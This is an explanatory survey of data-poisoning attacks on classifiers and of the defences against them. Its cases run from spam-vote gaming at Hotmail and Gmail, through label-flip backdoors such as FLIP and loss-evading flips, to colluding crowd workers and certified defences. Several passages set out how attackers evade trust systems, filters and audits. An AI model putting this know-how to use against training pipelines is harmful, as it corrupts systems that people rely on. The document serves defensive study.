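In *Microsoft v. Mizhen*, filed in June 2010, Microsoft alleged a similar scheme at Hotmail, its web mail service. The defendants allegedly opened millions of new accounts instead of hijacking existing ones, and *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) reports that they hired people to mark the spam as legitimate by hand. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports that the scheme allegedly moved up to 200,000 messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate of the main defendant then allegedly contacted Microsoft and cited the resulting statistics as proof that people wanted the mail.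 According to Microsoft's complaint, the company believed this and unblocked the messages.

Ramachandran and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and concluded that existing detection methods could not find the accounts casting fraudulent votes. One likely reason is that many detectors looked for accounts that send spam, and an account can vote without sending anything. A hijacked account may also have been used normally for years.

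Their own method uses clustering to group accounts that behave alike. One account that marks three messages as "not spam" looks harmless. But if 500 accounts all do this for mail from the same 40 addresses, and almost nobody else does, they are probably working together. Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, points out that a bot cannot act independently of the other bots in its network, which gives defenders a chance to observe the coordination. An attacker could hide the pattern by spreading votes over unrelated senders, but those votes would not help the attacker's own mail.

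The method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Ramachandran and colleagues describe it as nearly ten times more effective than earlier clustering methods used to find accounts that send spam. If they use "false positive rate" in the usual sense, the method wrongly flags 1,700 of every million innocent accounts. That is low enough for a provider to ignore votes from flagged accounts, since an innocent user loses very little, but locking people out of their mail would be harder to justify.

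### Three defences at Gmail

Spammers were still trying this several years later. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammer groups tried to skew Gmail's classifier by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences, calls these "attempts" and gives no figures for how much spam got through as a result. He recommends three defences, which Google may have changed since.

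The first defense is to stop a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A provider can cap the number of examples it accepts from each user, or give less weight to each further vote. If a user's second vote counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 100 votes from one account count as about five. An attacker with 100 accounts can still cast 100 votes at full weight by voting once from each.

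The cost of getting around a cap therefore depends on the price of accounts. Claburn (2010), in *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, reports that one defendant allegedly sold verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. At that price, an attacker who wanted 200,000 votes a day under a cap of ten votes per account would need 20,000 accounts, costing $300. A cap of one vote a day would raise the cost to $3,000, but the attacker could use the accounts again the next day. The lower cap would also discard most of the reports from the provider's most diligent users. Bursztein acknowledges that limits on each account or address encourage a black market in accounts and addresses. Providers also use these limits to slow down attackers who are testing a filter. A cap stops a single user or a few hijacked accounts from dominating the data, and it works better when accounts are expensive.

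The second defence is to compare each newly trained classifier with the previous one before relying on it. For example, the provider can run both on the same mail and count the messages on which they disagree. Having more accounts doesn't help the attacker hide a large change from this check, but a small change is easier to miss. If a spammer's campaign makes up one message in 10,000, a classifier that lets all of it through differs from its predecessor on only 0.01% of mail. An attacker could also change the classifier gradually. A shift of 0.1 percentage points a week may look normal every week and still add up to about 5 points in a year. Comparing the new classifier with one from several months earlier would make that drift easier to see.

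Comparing the two classifiers also can't show which one is right. When the new one accepts mail that the old one blocked, either attackers have skewed it or honest users have corrected a mistake, and somebody has to look at the messages to tell which.

The third defence is a golden dataset, a trusted set of known attacks and normal messages that a classifier must label accurately before the provider releases it. The attacker's accounts can't vote on these labels, so buying more accounts doesn't corrupt the test. The golden dataset is therefore the strongest of the three defences against an attack that damages the filter broadly.

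A golden dataset can only test for the kinds of mail it contains. Suppose it has 10,000 messages, 20 of which resemble the attacker's campaign. A classifier that gets all 20 wrong loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy and may still pass. Setting a separate pass mark for each type of attack would help, but a new campaign may not resemble anything in the set. Taylor and colleagues say the source and content of a dedicated campaign can change hourly.

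The last two defences also act only when the provider releases a new classifier. Sender reputation can change between releases, and the vote gaming attack exploits reputation directly, so a provider would need to check the votes before they affect the score.

### Giving more weight to reliable reporters

A provider can also give more weight to users who have reported accurately in the past. Zheleva and colleagues designed a system of this kind and tested it on 30 days of real reports. It groups nearly identical messages into campaigns and gives each user a trust score $t$ between 0 and 1. New users start at 0. When the system has identified a campaign as spam, it rewards some of the first people who reported it by changing their scores to

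$$t+\alpha(1-t).$$

If a user marks a message from such a campaign as "not spam", the score falls to

$$(1-\beta)t.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the reward and $\beta$ the size of the penalty. A user can earn at most one reward per period, such as a day, but receives a penalty for every wrong "not spam" vote. Only users above a minimum score count as trusted. The system marks a campaign as spam when the combined scores of the trusted users who reported it pass a threshold.

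With $\alpha=0.1$ and a minimum score of 0.9, a new account needs 22 daily rewards to become trusted. If $\beta=0.9$, one wrong "not spam" vote then cuts its score to about 0.09, and it needs another 21 rewards to recover. A spammer would therefore have to behave well for three weeks to cast one false vote. However, the penalty applies only if the system has identified the campaign as spam, so the account's score doesn't drop if too few trusted users report the campaign.

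Spammers can also easily earn rewards by reporting their own spam, and Zheleva and colleagues warn that they can make sure they report it first. A spammer could send a worthless campaign, report it at once from many accounts and collect the rewards when other users confirm the reports. Choosing at random which early reporters to reward, as Zheleva and colleagues suggest, slows this down.

A simulation of 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious, tested how much the size of the rewards and penalties matters. The malicious users filed half of all reports, and 30% of their reports were correct.

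| Reward $\alpha$ | Penalty $\beta$ | Malicious share of trusted users | Share of honest users who became trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |

Small rewards and large penalties kept malicious users out of the trusted group but also excluded 22% of honest users. Simulated attackers who always reported correctly still became trusted under these settings, because their records looked like those of honest users. They made up less than 20% of the trusted group when they held 15% of all accounts. Zheleva and colleagues conclude that the system may not work for a provider where most users are malicious.

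In this design, an attacker whose accounts have gained this trust cannot use them to vote a spam campaign into people's inboxes, because only "spam" reports count towards a verdict. Zheleva and colleagues left out "not spam" verdicts partly because honest users supply so few. The attacker could still stop reporting spam after joining the trusted group. If the threshold is a fixed share of that group, the honest members may then be too few to reach it.

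The attacker could also get someone else's mail blocked. In the tests on real reports, the minimum score was 0.3, one reward was enough to reach it, and the spam threshold was 0.2% of the number of trusted users. With 34,803 trusted users, about 232 accounts at the minimum score could get a message marked as spam. Private letters are fairly safe because the attacker's accounts would have to receive nearly the same text, but newsletters are exposed. Bursztein reports that attackers turn feedback against legitimate content, as in 2017, when users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app. He advises providers to check whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before penalising anyone.

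A higher threshold would make such attacks harder, but the system would miss more spam. The 34,803 trusted users were less than 1% of the provider's accounts, yet 43.8% of the spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter were reported by at least one of them. That share fell considerably when the system required more than one report. Faster reports help stop a campaign before it reaches many people, and trusted users were on average at least a day faster than other users for 35.6% of campaigns and slower for only 6%. These results come from an offline test in which no one was trying to game the system.

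Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* describes a commercial service that filtered mail for about 180 million people at the time. The service also weights reporters by their past agreement with others. It aims to decide whether a message is spam from the first few reports, which limits how many people see a new campaign but could give a few accounts with good records a large effect.

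### When the labels are correct

An attacker can also damage a spam filter without any wrong labels. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, using SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam. The attacker sends the victim spam filled with words that are common in legitimate mail. The victim correctly labels it "spam", and the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

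SpamBayes starts by giving each word the score

$$\frac{s}{s+h},$$

where $s$ is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and $h$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 points to spam. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and "turbine" appears in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages. Its score is 0.09. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.83. Because one message can contain a whole dictionary, the same 101 messages can raise the scores of tens of thousands of words.

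Nelson and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. When attack messages containing 90,000 common words from internet newsgroups made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An attack that made up only 2% of messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. The attacker aims to make the filter so unreliable that the victim turns it off and sees the spammer's advertisements again.

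A targeted version blocks one particular message. For example, a company competing for a contract might send the customer spam containing a rival's name and products, so that the filter blocks the rival's bid. In tests on 20 target messages, the attacker added 300 messages to a training set of 5,000. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in a target, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

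The people labelling the attack messages are honest and their labels are correct, so defences that look for dishonest voters would not help here. Nelson and colleagues instead measured each message's effect by training small filters with and without it. They discarded the message if it made the results on other mail much worse. In a preliminary test, this method caught every dictionary message and wrongly discarded none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

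The same test could not distinguish the targeted messages from ordinary spam. The targeted messages are meant to block a bid that has not arrived yet, so they may not visibly worsen the filtering of mail the defender already has. A golden dataset has the same weakness unless it includes something similar to the bid.

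## Experiments that choose which labels to flip

Researchers can measure how much damage false labels do by flipping labels themselves and comparing the resulting model with one trained on the original labels. Many of these experiments use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as trucks, deer and dogs.

### Attacks on support vector machines

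The early experiments attacked the support vector machine, one of the standard classifiers of the time. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published an attack in 2011, and Xiao and colleagues published others in 2012 and 2015. In its simplest form, the machine gives an email $x$ the score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and calls it spam if the score is positive. With $y_i=1$ for spam and $y_i=-1$ for legitimate mail, training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

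$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_if(x_i)\big).$$

The first term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets how much the errors count relative to it. An email has zero loss if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Otherwise, its loss is the amount by which the score falls short of that. An obvious spam message with a score of 4 has zero loss, but relabeling it as legitimate raises its loss to 5.

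The attacker therefore faces one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is the training, which turns any set of labels into a classifier. The outer problem is to find the labels $\tilde y$ whose classifier makes the most errors:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \text{error}(f_{\tilde y})\quad\text{with at most }k\text{ labels flipped},$$

where $f_{\tilde y}$ is the machine trained on $\tilde y$. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, credits Biggio and colleagues with this two-level formulation of poisoning. Trying every possibility is hopeless. With 1,000 emails and a budget of 50 flips there are about $10^{85}$ sets to choose from, and the attacker would have to train a machine on each. Xiao and colleagues used approximate searches instead, and the flips they found generally did more damage than the same number of random ones.

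The difference is easy to see on a single scale of suspiciousness. Suppose 50 legitimate emails lie at −0.1, −0.2 and so on down to −5, and 50 spam emails at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the machine sets only the threshold between them. Every email on the wrong side of the threshold, or within 1 of it, pulls on it with equal force. Spam pulls the threshold down and legitimate mail pulls it up, so it settles at 0 and the machine makes no errors.

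Now an attacker relabels the ten most obvious spam messages as legitimate. All ten flips raise the threshold, which ends up at 0.5. Four spam messages now get through and a fifth lies exactly on the threshold. If the attacker had flipped the five most obvious messages on each side, the effects would have cancelled out and the threshold would have stayed at 0. Random flips also fall about evenly on the two sides, so most of their effect cancels out.

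### What random flips do

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured the effect of random label flips on three common classifiers. They trained each on 8,000 images from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Two of them, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, classify an image using weighted sums of its pixel values. The third, a random forest, takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 correctly labelled test images that each classifier got right.

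| Data and classifier | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1 | 87.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| MNIST, support vector machine | 84.0 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, support vector machine | 76.7 | 71.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
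| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

The two linear classifiers lost up to 7 percentage points. In theory, random flips don't change the best rule given enough data, but these classifiers had nearly 8,000 weights to set from 8,000 images, so they could probably fit individual wrong labels. The forest never lost more than 0.75 points, which could be due to chance in a test of this size.

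The forest's stability is no evidence that it would withstand an attacker. Voting among trees reduces the effect of wrong labels scattered across the data, but it would not help against flips concentrated on one kind of image, as in the example with ten topics.

### Forty-eight trucks

Dahme aimed the flips at a single class. The data were about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, and the model was a small neural network that sorted them into six types. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks only 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as "car", which is 0.5% of the dataset. The retrained model classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, on average over three runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before the attack.

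A rare class can hide an attack because overall accuracy is a weighted average. If class $c$ makes up a share $\beta_c$ of the test set and the model gets a share $a_c$ of it right, overall accuracy is

$$A=\sum_c\beta_c a_c.$$

An attack that lowers accuracy only on trucks changes one term of this sum. Even if the model goes from recognising every truck to recognising none, $A$ falls by only $\beta_{\text{truck}}$, or 2.7 percentage points. The maximum fall is smaller for rarer classes.

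The training set contained about 182 truck recordings, so the 48 labels Dahme flipped were a small share of the dataset but 26% of the trucks. It is still surprising that this was enough, since 134 truck recordings kept the correct label. One possible explanation is that some cars sound like trucks. If 87 of the roughly 5,700 cars in the training set do, then the flipped labels bring the number of "car" labels among recordings with that sound above the number of "truck" labels.

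Some of the other figures should be read with caution. A program that always answered "car" would be right 84.4% of the time, and the model was only about 3 points better than that before the attack. If it had recognised every truck at that point, its accuracy should have dropped by 2.6 points. It did not drop at all, so either the model was already getting many trucks wrong or its results on other classes happened to improve. Dahme also lists a test with 192 flipped trucks, but the training set contained only 182.

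An operator can detect this attack by checking accuracy separately for each class, as long as the test labels are correct. Dahme also recommends signing the label files cryptographically, so that an intruder or a dishonest contractor can't change them unnoticed between annotation and training. Signing doesn't help if the annotator entered false labels, because the labels were already wrong when the files were signed.

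### Wrong labels that look normal

Many methods for noisy labels look for examples that are hard for the model to fit. They usually measure this by the loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. If a model gives a photo a 95% probability of showing a cat and a 1% probability of showing a dog, the label "cat" has a loss of 0.05 and the label "dog" has a loss of 4.6.

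Early in training, a neural network tends to learn patterns that many examples share, and memorises individual exceptions later. A randomly mislabelled photo contradicts the shared pattern, so its loss stays high for some time. Methods that discard the examples with the highest losses, or give them less weight, can therefore remove many accidental errors.

An attacker can avoid such errors. *BadLabel* (2023) describes a way to choose examples and new labels so that the losses of wrong and correct labels become indistinguishable. For example, a photo of a small dog that looks like a cat may already have a moderate loss under its correct label, and relabelling it "cat" changes the loss little. A filter strict enough to remove it would also remove correctly labelled photos that are hard to recognise. These flips greatly reduced the accuracy of existing methods for learning from noisy labels.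 *BadLabel* also describes a defence, which perturbs the labels during each pass through the data so that the losses of wrong and correct labels differ again.

A high loss can also mean that an example is useful. Engineers who can't train on all their data often keep the examples with the highest losses, because a model learns little from examples it already gets right. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, flipped 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and then kept a quarter of the images. A model trained on a random quarter reached 81.8% accuracy, but one trained on the quarter with the highest scores on EL2N, a standard measure of error early in training, reached only 27.5% because that quarter included the mislabeled images.

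They also worked out when keeping the examples with the highest losses must give a dirtier dataset than picking at random. The condition uses the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 1 for a perfect detector of wrong labels and 0.5 for a useless one. Suppose the selection keeps a share $\alpha$ of the data and is no more contaminated than a random sample. Then it leaves out at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the wrong labels and keeps at least a share $\alpha$ of the correct ones. The correct label therefore has the higher loss in at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ of all pairs of one wrong and one correct label, so the AUROC is at most $1-\alpha(1-\alpha)$. If the AUROC is above this limit, the selection must be dirtier than a random sample. When a quarter of the data is kept, the limit is about 0.81.

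The proposed alternative trains three models briefly and ranks the examples by loss in each, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. An example with an average rank of $\bar\rho$ scores $\bar\rho(1-\bar\rho)$. A mislabelled photo that all three models rank near 0.98 scores 0.02. A borderline photo with ranks of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.25, so it is kept. With a quarter of the data kept, this rule beat random selection by 3.8 to 11.3 percentage points in every test with wrong labels.

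Horváth and colleagues claim this advantage only where wrong labels mostly have high losses, with an AUROC of at least 0.75. They tested one deliberately damaging pattern, flipping the labels of the examples that most influenced training, but those flips make the wrong labels stand out more. The claim does not extend to flips like those in *BadLabel*, which are designed to bring the AUROC close to 0.5.

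### Backdoors made only of labels

In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small mark, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. The attacker usually adds the mark to some training images and relabels them. When Khan and Abusaqer did this with a small white square in the corner, between 96.7% and 100% of test images with the square got the attacker's label. Someone who looked through the training images could have found the squares.

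An attack named FLIP installs a backdoor by changing only the labels of the training images. The attacker first trains models on a copy of the data with an ordinary backdoor and records how their weights change. A search then looks for labels on the original images that would make a new model's weights change in the same way. Finally, the attacker flips the labels where the search most strongly favours a wrong answer. The attacker activates the backdoor later by adding its trigger to an image for the finished model to classify.

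Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flipped labels, 3% of the training set. The trigger was a faint wave pattern. The model classified 99.7% of trucks with the pattern as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. A defender who knew the normal accuracy might notice the drop, but the drop wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

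Filtering by loss works badly here. To catch 90% of the flipped labels in the truck attack, a loss filter had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images. In a similar attack that made the model classify dogs as cats, the filter had to delete 29,393, more than half of the training set.

The better defences use features, the numbers by which a neural network represents an image. A defender can check whether an image's label agrees with the labels of its nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar features. But a network trained on the poisoned labels learns to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats. On the dog attack, the neighbour check with such a network had an AUROC of 0.546, little better than guessing. Dey and Islam then ran the same check on features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, and the AUROC rose to 0.967. With a network trained on the correct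 labels, which a real defender would not have, it was 0.995, so the poisoned labels had caused the problem.

Their best audit on DINOv2 features averages the features of all images with the same label and flags an image if its features are closer to another class's average than to its own class's. They compared it with SPECTRE, a leading defence that looks for unusual clusters in the poisoned model's own features. They retrained the model after each defence had deleted the images it flagged.

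| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks to deer | Audit on DINOv2 features | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs to cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs to cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs to cats | Audit on DINOv2 features | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

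The dog attack is harder to stop because some dogs look like cats. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class would fit in with their neighbours if given the other class's label. They found 265 dogs that would fit in as "cat" but no trucks that would fit in as "deer". In two other attacks, with 72 and 82 such images, the audit also left about a quarter of the attack's success in place.

A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. On the dog attack, a standard tool for finding label errors had a slightly higher AUROC than the audit, 0.959 against 0.951. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time with that tool and 26% with the audit. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but the defender deletes only the top-ranked images.

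When the attacker knew about the audit and chose flips to evade it, the audit found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5%. Catching more flips barely helped, since deleting 5% of the data with either method lowered the attack's success by only 4 or 5 percentage points. But evasion also weakened the attack, and when limited to flips that looked ordinary, the dog attack succeeded less than 30% of the time even without a defence.

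All these results come from one dataset and one type of network. Dey and Islam point out that DINOv2 is already very good at recognising the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10. Its features may be much less useful for medical scans or satellite images, which they did not test.

### Counting votes to prove a limit

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that defences based on rules of thumb have often failed once attackers adapted to them. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that a given prediction cannot change unless the attacker corrupts more than a stated number of training examples, whatever method the attacker uses.

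*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates from a vote. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every new case. Each training example belongs to only one part, so one corrupted example can affect only one model. Suppose 100 models vote on an email, with 61 votes for "legitimate", 31 for "spam" and 8 for "advertising". In the worst case, a corrupted example switches one vote from "legitimate" to "spam", which shrinks the gap of 30 votes by two. After 15 such switches, both answers have 46 votes. The email's classification is therefore safe against 15 corrupted examples if ties go to "legitimate", and against 14 if they go to "spam".

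In general, let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and let ties go to the class with the lower number. The prediction survives at least

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

corrupted examples. The bracket $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ adds 1 for a rival that would win a tie, and the outer brackets mean rounding down.

The proof requires that corrupting one example cannot move others into different parts, so a fixed rule assigns each example according to its own content. If that content includes the label, a flip can move the example to another part and affect two models. Levine and Feizi avoid this for label-flipping attacks by using a rule that ignores labels. Since the attacker in this setting cannot change the images, every model can also learn from all the images without their labels and use labels only for the images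 in its own part.

With this method, at least half of the MNIST test images kept their predicted class against more than 600 flipped labels, or 1% of the training set. For CIFAR-10, the number was over 300. If the attacker could also add or remove images, the CIFAR-10 number fell to nine.

These guarantees require many models, each trained on a small share of the data. Even a unanimous vote of $k$ models survives at most $k/2$ switched votes, so surviving 600 flips takes at least 1,200 models. With 60,000 training images, each model then has at most 50 labels to learn from. Models trained on so few labels are less accurate, which limits how large the gap in the vote can be.

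The calculation assumes that a single flip is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the winner. The standard calculation guarantees the prediction against three flips. But if the defender can prove that changing any model's vote takes at least eight flips, an attacker must change four votes with 32 flips, so the prediction survives 31. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute the number of flips needed for each model, then find the fewest that would change the result of the vote. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, ten models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips than 1,000 models under the standard calculation.

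Finding the number for each model requires solving the attacker's two-level problem exactly. This is possible because an extremely wide neural network, trained in a suitable way, behaves like a support vector machine. An earlier exact method handled only a few hundred training examples, while the new one is fast enough for CIFAR-10. The exact result applies only to infinitely wide networks, so the defender has to use looser bounds for networks of ordinary size.

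A certificate also cannot protect a case with few labels. If an attacker can flip half of the labels on a new product, the labels support both answers equally, as with the new sender's mail, and adding more models to the vote does not change that. A certificate proves only that a prediction stays the same, so a model that was wrong before the attack can have its wrong answer certified.

### Smoothing over labels

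A defender can get another kind of certificate by deliberately adding random label noise. The defender makes many copies of the training data, flips each label in each copy with a fixed probability $q$ below one half, trains a model on each copy, and takes the majority answer. The random flips partly mask the attacker's few flips.

With two classes, a simple bound follows from looking at a single label. If the correct label is "spam", a noisy copy contains "spam" with probability $1-q$ and "fine" with probability $q$. An attacker who flips the label swaps these two probabilities. Any particular noisy copy thus becomes at most $(1-q)/q$ times as likely as before, and so does any result of training on it. If the losing answer had a share $p$ of the votes, its share after $r$ flips is at most

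$$\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{r}p,$$

and the prediction is safe as long as this is below one half. Suppose the losing answer has 10% of the votes. With $q=0.4$, each flip can raise its share by a factor of 1.5, so the prediction survives three flips. With $q=0.45$ the factor is 1.22 and the prediction survives eight. More noise gives a better guarantee for the same vote, but the models then learn from worse labels, so a lead of 90% to 10% becomes harder to reach.

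*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) introduced this defence against flipped labels. It uses linear classifiers so that the defender can calculate the expected vote directly instead of training thousands of models. The defence greatly reduced accuracy. Levine and Feizi report that on MNIST it classified fewer than 60% of the images correctly and could not certify most images against 200 flips. Their own partition method kept accuracy above 93%.

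*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines noise with bagging, in which each model trains on a small random sample of the data. If the attacker has corrupted 1% of the examples, a sample of 30 is clean 74% of the time. The attacker can affect the other 26% of the models, so bagging can certify a prediction if the winning label leads the vote by more than 52 percentage points. Above a corruption rate of about 2.3%, fewer than half of the samples are clean, so bagging cannot certify even a unanimous vote.

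Adding noise to the images and labels inside each sample can raise this limit, because a corrupted example that gets into a sample then has less influence. In distinguishing the digit 1 from the digit 7, Rose and Oprea obtained certificates for up to 3.5% of the training data, about 455 of 13,007 images. The attacker in this test could change each corrupted image's label but could alter the image itself only slightly.

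This is one of the easiest tasks in image recognition, and the vote still needed 10,000 models. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes. With ten classes it made results worse, probably because the label is the only information the model gets about the correct answer. An operator could hardly train a large modern model a thousand times, so for now these certificates are mainly practical for small models.

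### When random errors help an attacker

Random label noise is more harmful than its effect on ordinary accuracy suggests. A large neural network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, which researchers call interpolation. The network may then give wrong answers in a small region around each mislabeled example. Few ordinary inputs fall into these regions, but someone may be able to move an input into one by altering it slightly. A model's adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which some small change leads to a wrong answer.

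Suppose a dataset has 1,000 equally common kinds of post, with ten labelled examples of each, and a model memorises all 10,000 labels. Suppose also that anyone can reword a post to resemble any other of the same kind. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, the chance that a given kind has at least one wrong label is $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. Anyone can then get a wrong answer about a post of that kind by rewording it to resemble the mislabelled example. An attacker who chose the 100 wrong labels would put each on a different kind and affect 10% of kinds, hardly more than random errors would.

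*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that if a model fits labels that are wrong at random with probability $\eta$, its adversarial risk is at least of the order of $\eta$. It also shows that uniform noise is almost as harmful to adversarial risk as the worst poisoning at the same rate. The result concerns models that fit the wrong labels, so it doesn't contradict the theorem that random flips leave the best rule unchanged. The paper also cites experiments in which deliberate poisoning reduced ordinary test accuracy about as much as uniform noise did on some datasets. The advantage of choosing the flips therefore depends on the data and the attacker's goal.

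Uniform noise is harmful here because it reaches every common kind of input. If the same number of wrong labels falls only on very rare inputs, a model can fit them all with almost no adversarial risk. But like overall accuracy, that risk is an average over all inputs, so it can be close to zero even when the model misclassifies every truck.

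## Crowd workers who collude

Asking several workers the same question works well if their mistakes are independent. A group that agrees on its answers in advance can outvote honest workers, and the standard way of giving more weight to accurate workers can increase the group's influence.

### Combining repeated answers

The simplest way to combine workers' labels is to take the majority answer. Suppose three honest workers each label an item "spam" or "fine", and each is independently right 80% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

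| Workers who join the three honest ones | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 89.6% |
| Two who guess independently | 82.4% |
| Two who toss one coin and both give its answer | 75.2% |
| Two who both give the same wrong answer | 51.2% |

Two workers who guess independently disagree half of the time. Their votes then cancel out, and the majority of the honest workers decides. Two workers who share a coin toss always agree, so their votes never cancel out. Each is still right as often as an independent guesser, so the further loss of 7.2 percentage points comes only from their coordination. If the two always agree on the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three honest workers are.

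A majority vote gives a careful worker and a careless one the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a way to estimate each person's error rate without knowing any correct answers. They had patient records in mind, where observers make errors and the true answer may be unavailable. The method starts from a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority answers, and then alternates between two steps, which Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version, sets out. One step estimates each worker's error rates by comparing the worker's answers with the current guesses. The other uses those error rates to improve the guesses:

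$$\Pr(\text{correct label is }c)\ \propto\ p_c\prod_w e_w(y_w,c).$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of items whose correct label is $c$, $y_w$ is worker $w$'s answer, and $e_w(y_w,c)$ is the probability that worker $w$ gives that answer when $c$ is correct. For example, suppose "spam" and "fine" are equally common, and a worker who is right 90% of the time answers "spam" while two who are right 60% of the time answer "fine". The first answer gives odds of 9 to 1 for "spam", and the other two together give odds of 2.25 to 1 for "fine". The combined odds are 4 to 1 for "spam", even though most of the workers answered "fine".

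Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the workers' errors are independent, meaning that among items with the same correct label, one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The 89.6% figure for a majority vote assumes this too. Dawid and Skene's model also gives each worker a fixed error rate for all items with the same correct label. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, point out that this excludes colluders, except those who give the wrong label every time.

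### When agreement looks like accuracy

The two workers who share a coin toss can do far more damage to this method than to a majority vote. Suppose they and the three honest workers label a large number of items, half of them spam, and the method estimates a single accuracy for each worker. At first, the honest workers agree with the majority 76% of the time and the coin tossers 74%, partly because the coin tossers' own two votes help decide the majority. Repeating the two steps widens the error. By the seventh round of estimates, the coin tossers appear to be right 95% of the time and the honest workers 53%. The estimates settle at 100% and 50%, so a coin toss determines each final label.

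The independence assumption causes this. Two workers guessing independently would agree on only about half of the items, so under that assumption the most likely explanation for perfect agreement over hundreds of items is that both workers know the answers. This false explanation fits the data better than the true accuracies do unless at least seven honest workers label every item.

### Honest until it matters

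Colluders can also earn their high ratings. If a worker is right with probability $p$, the best weight for that worker's vote is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 1.39 for a worker who is right 80% of the time, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%. Two colluders might research ordinary items carefully, get 95% of them right, and lie together about the one message they were hired to get through. If the three honest workers all label that message correctly, their votes add up to 4.16, but the colluders' add up to 5.89. A simple majority would have given the correct label. A single liar with a record of 99% would also outvote all three honest workers.

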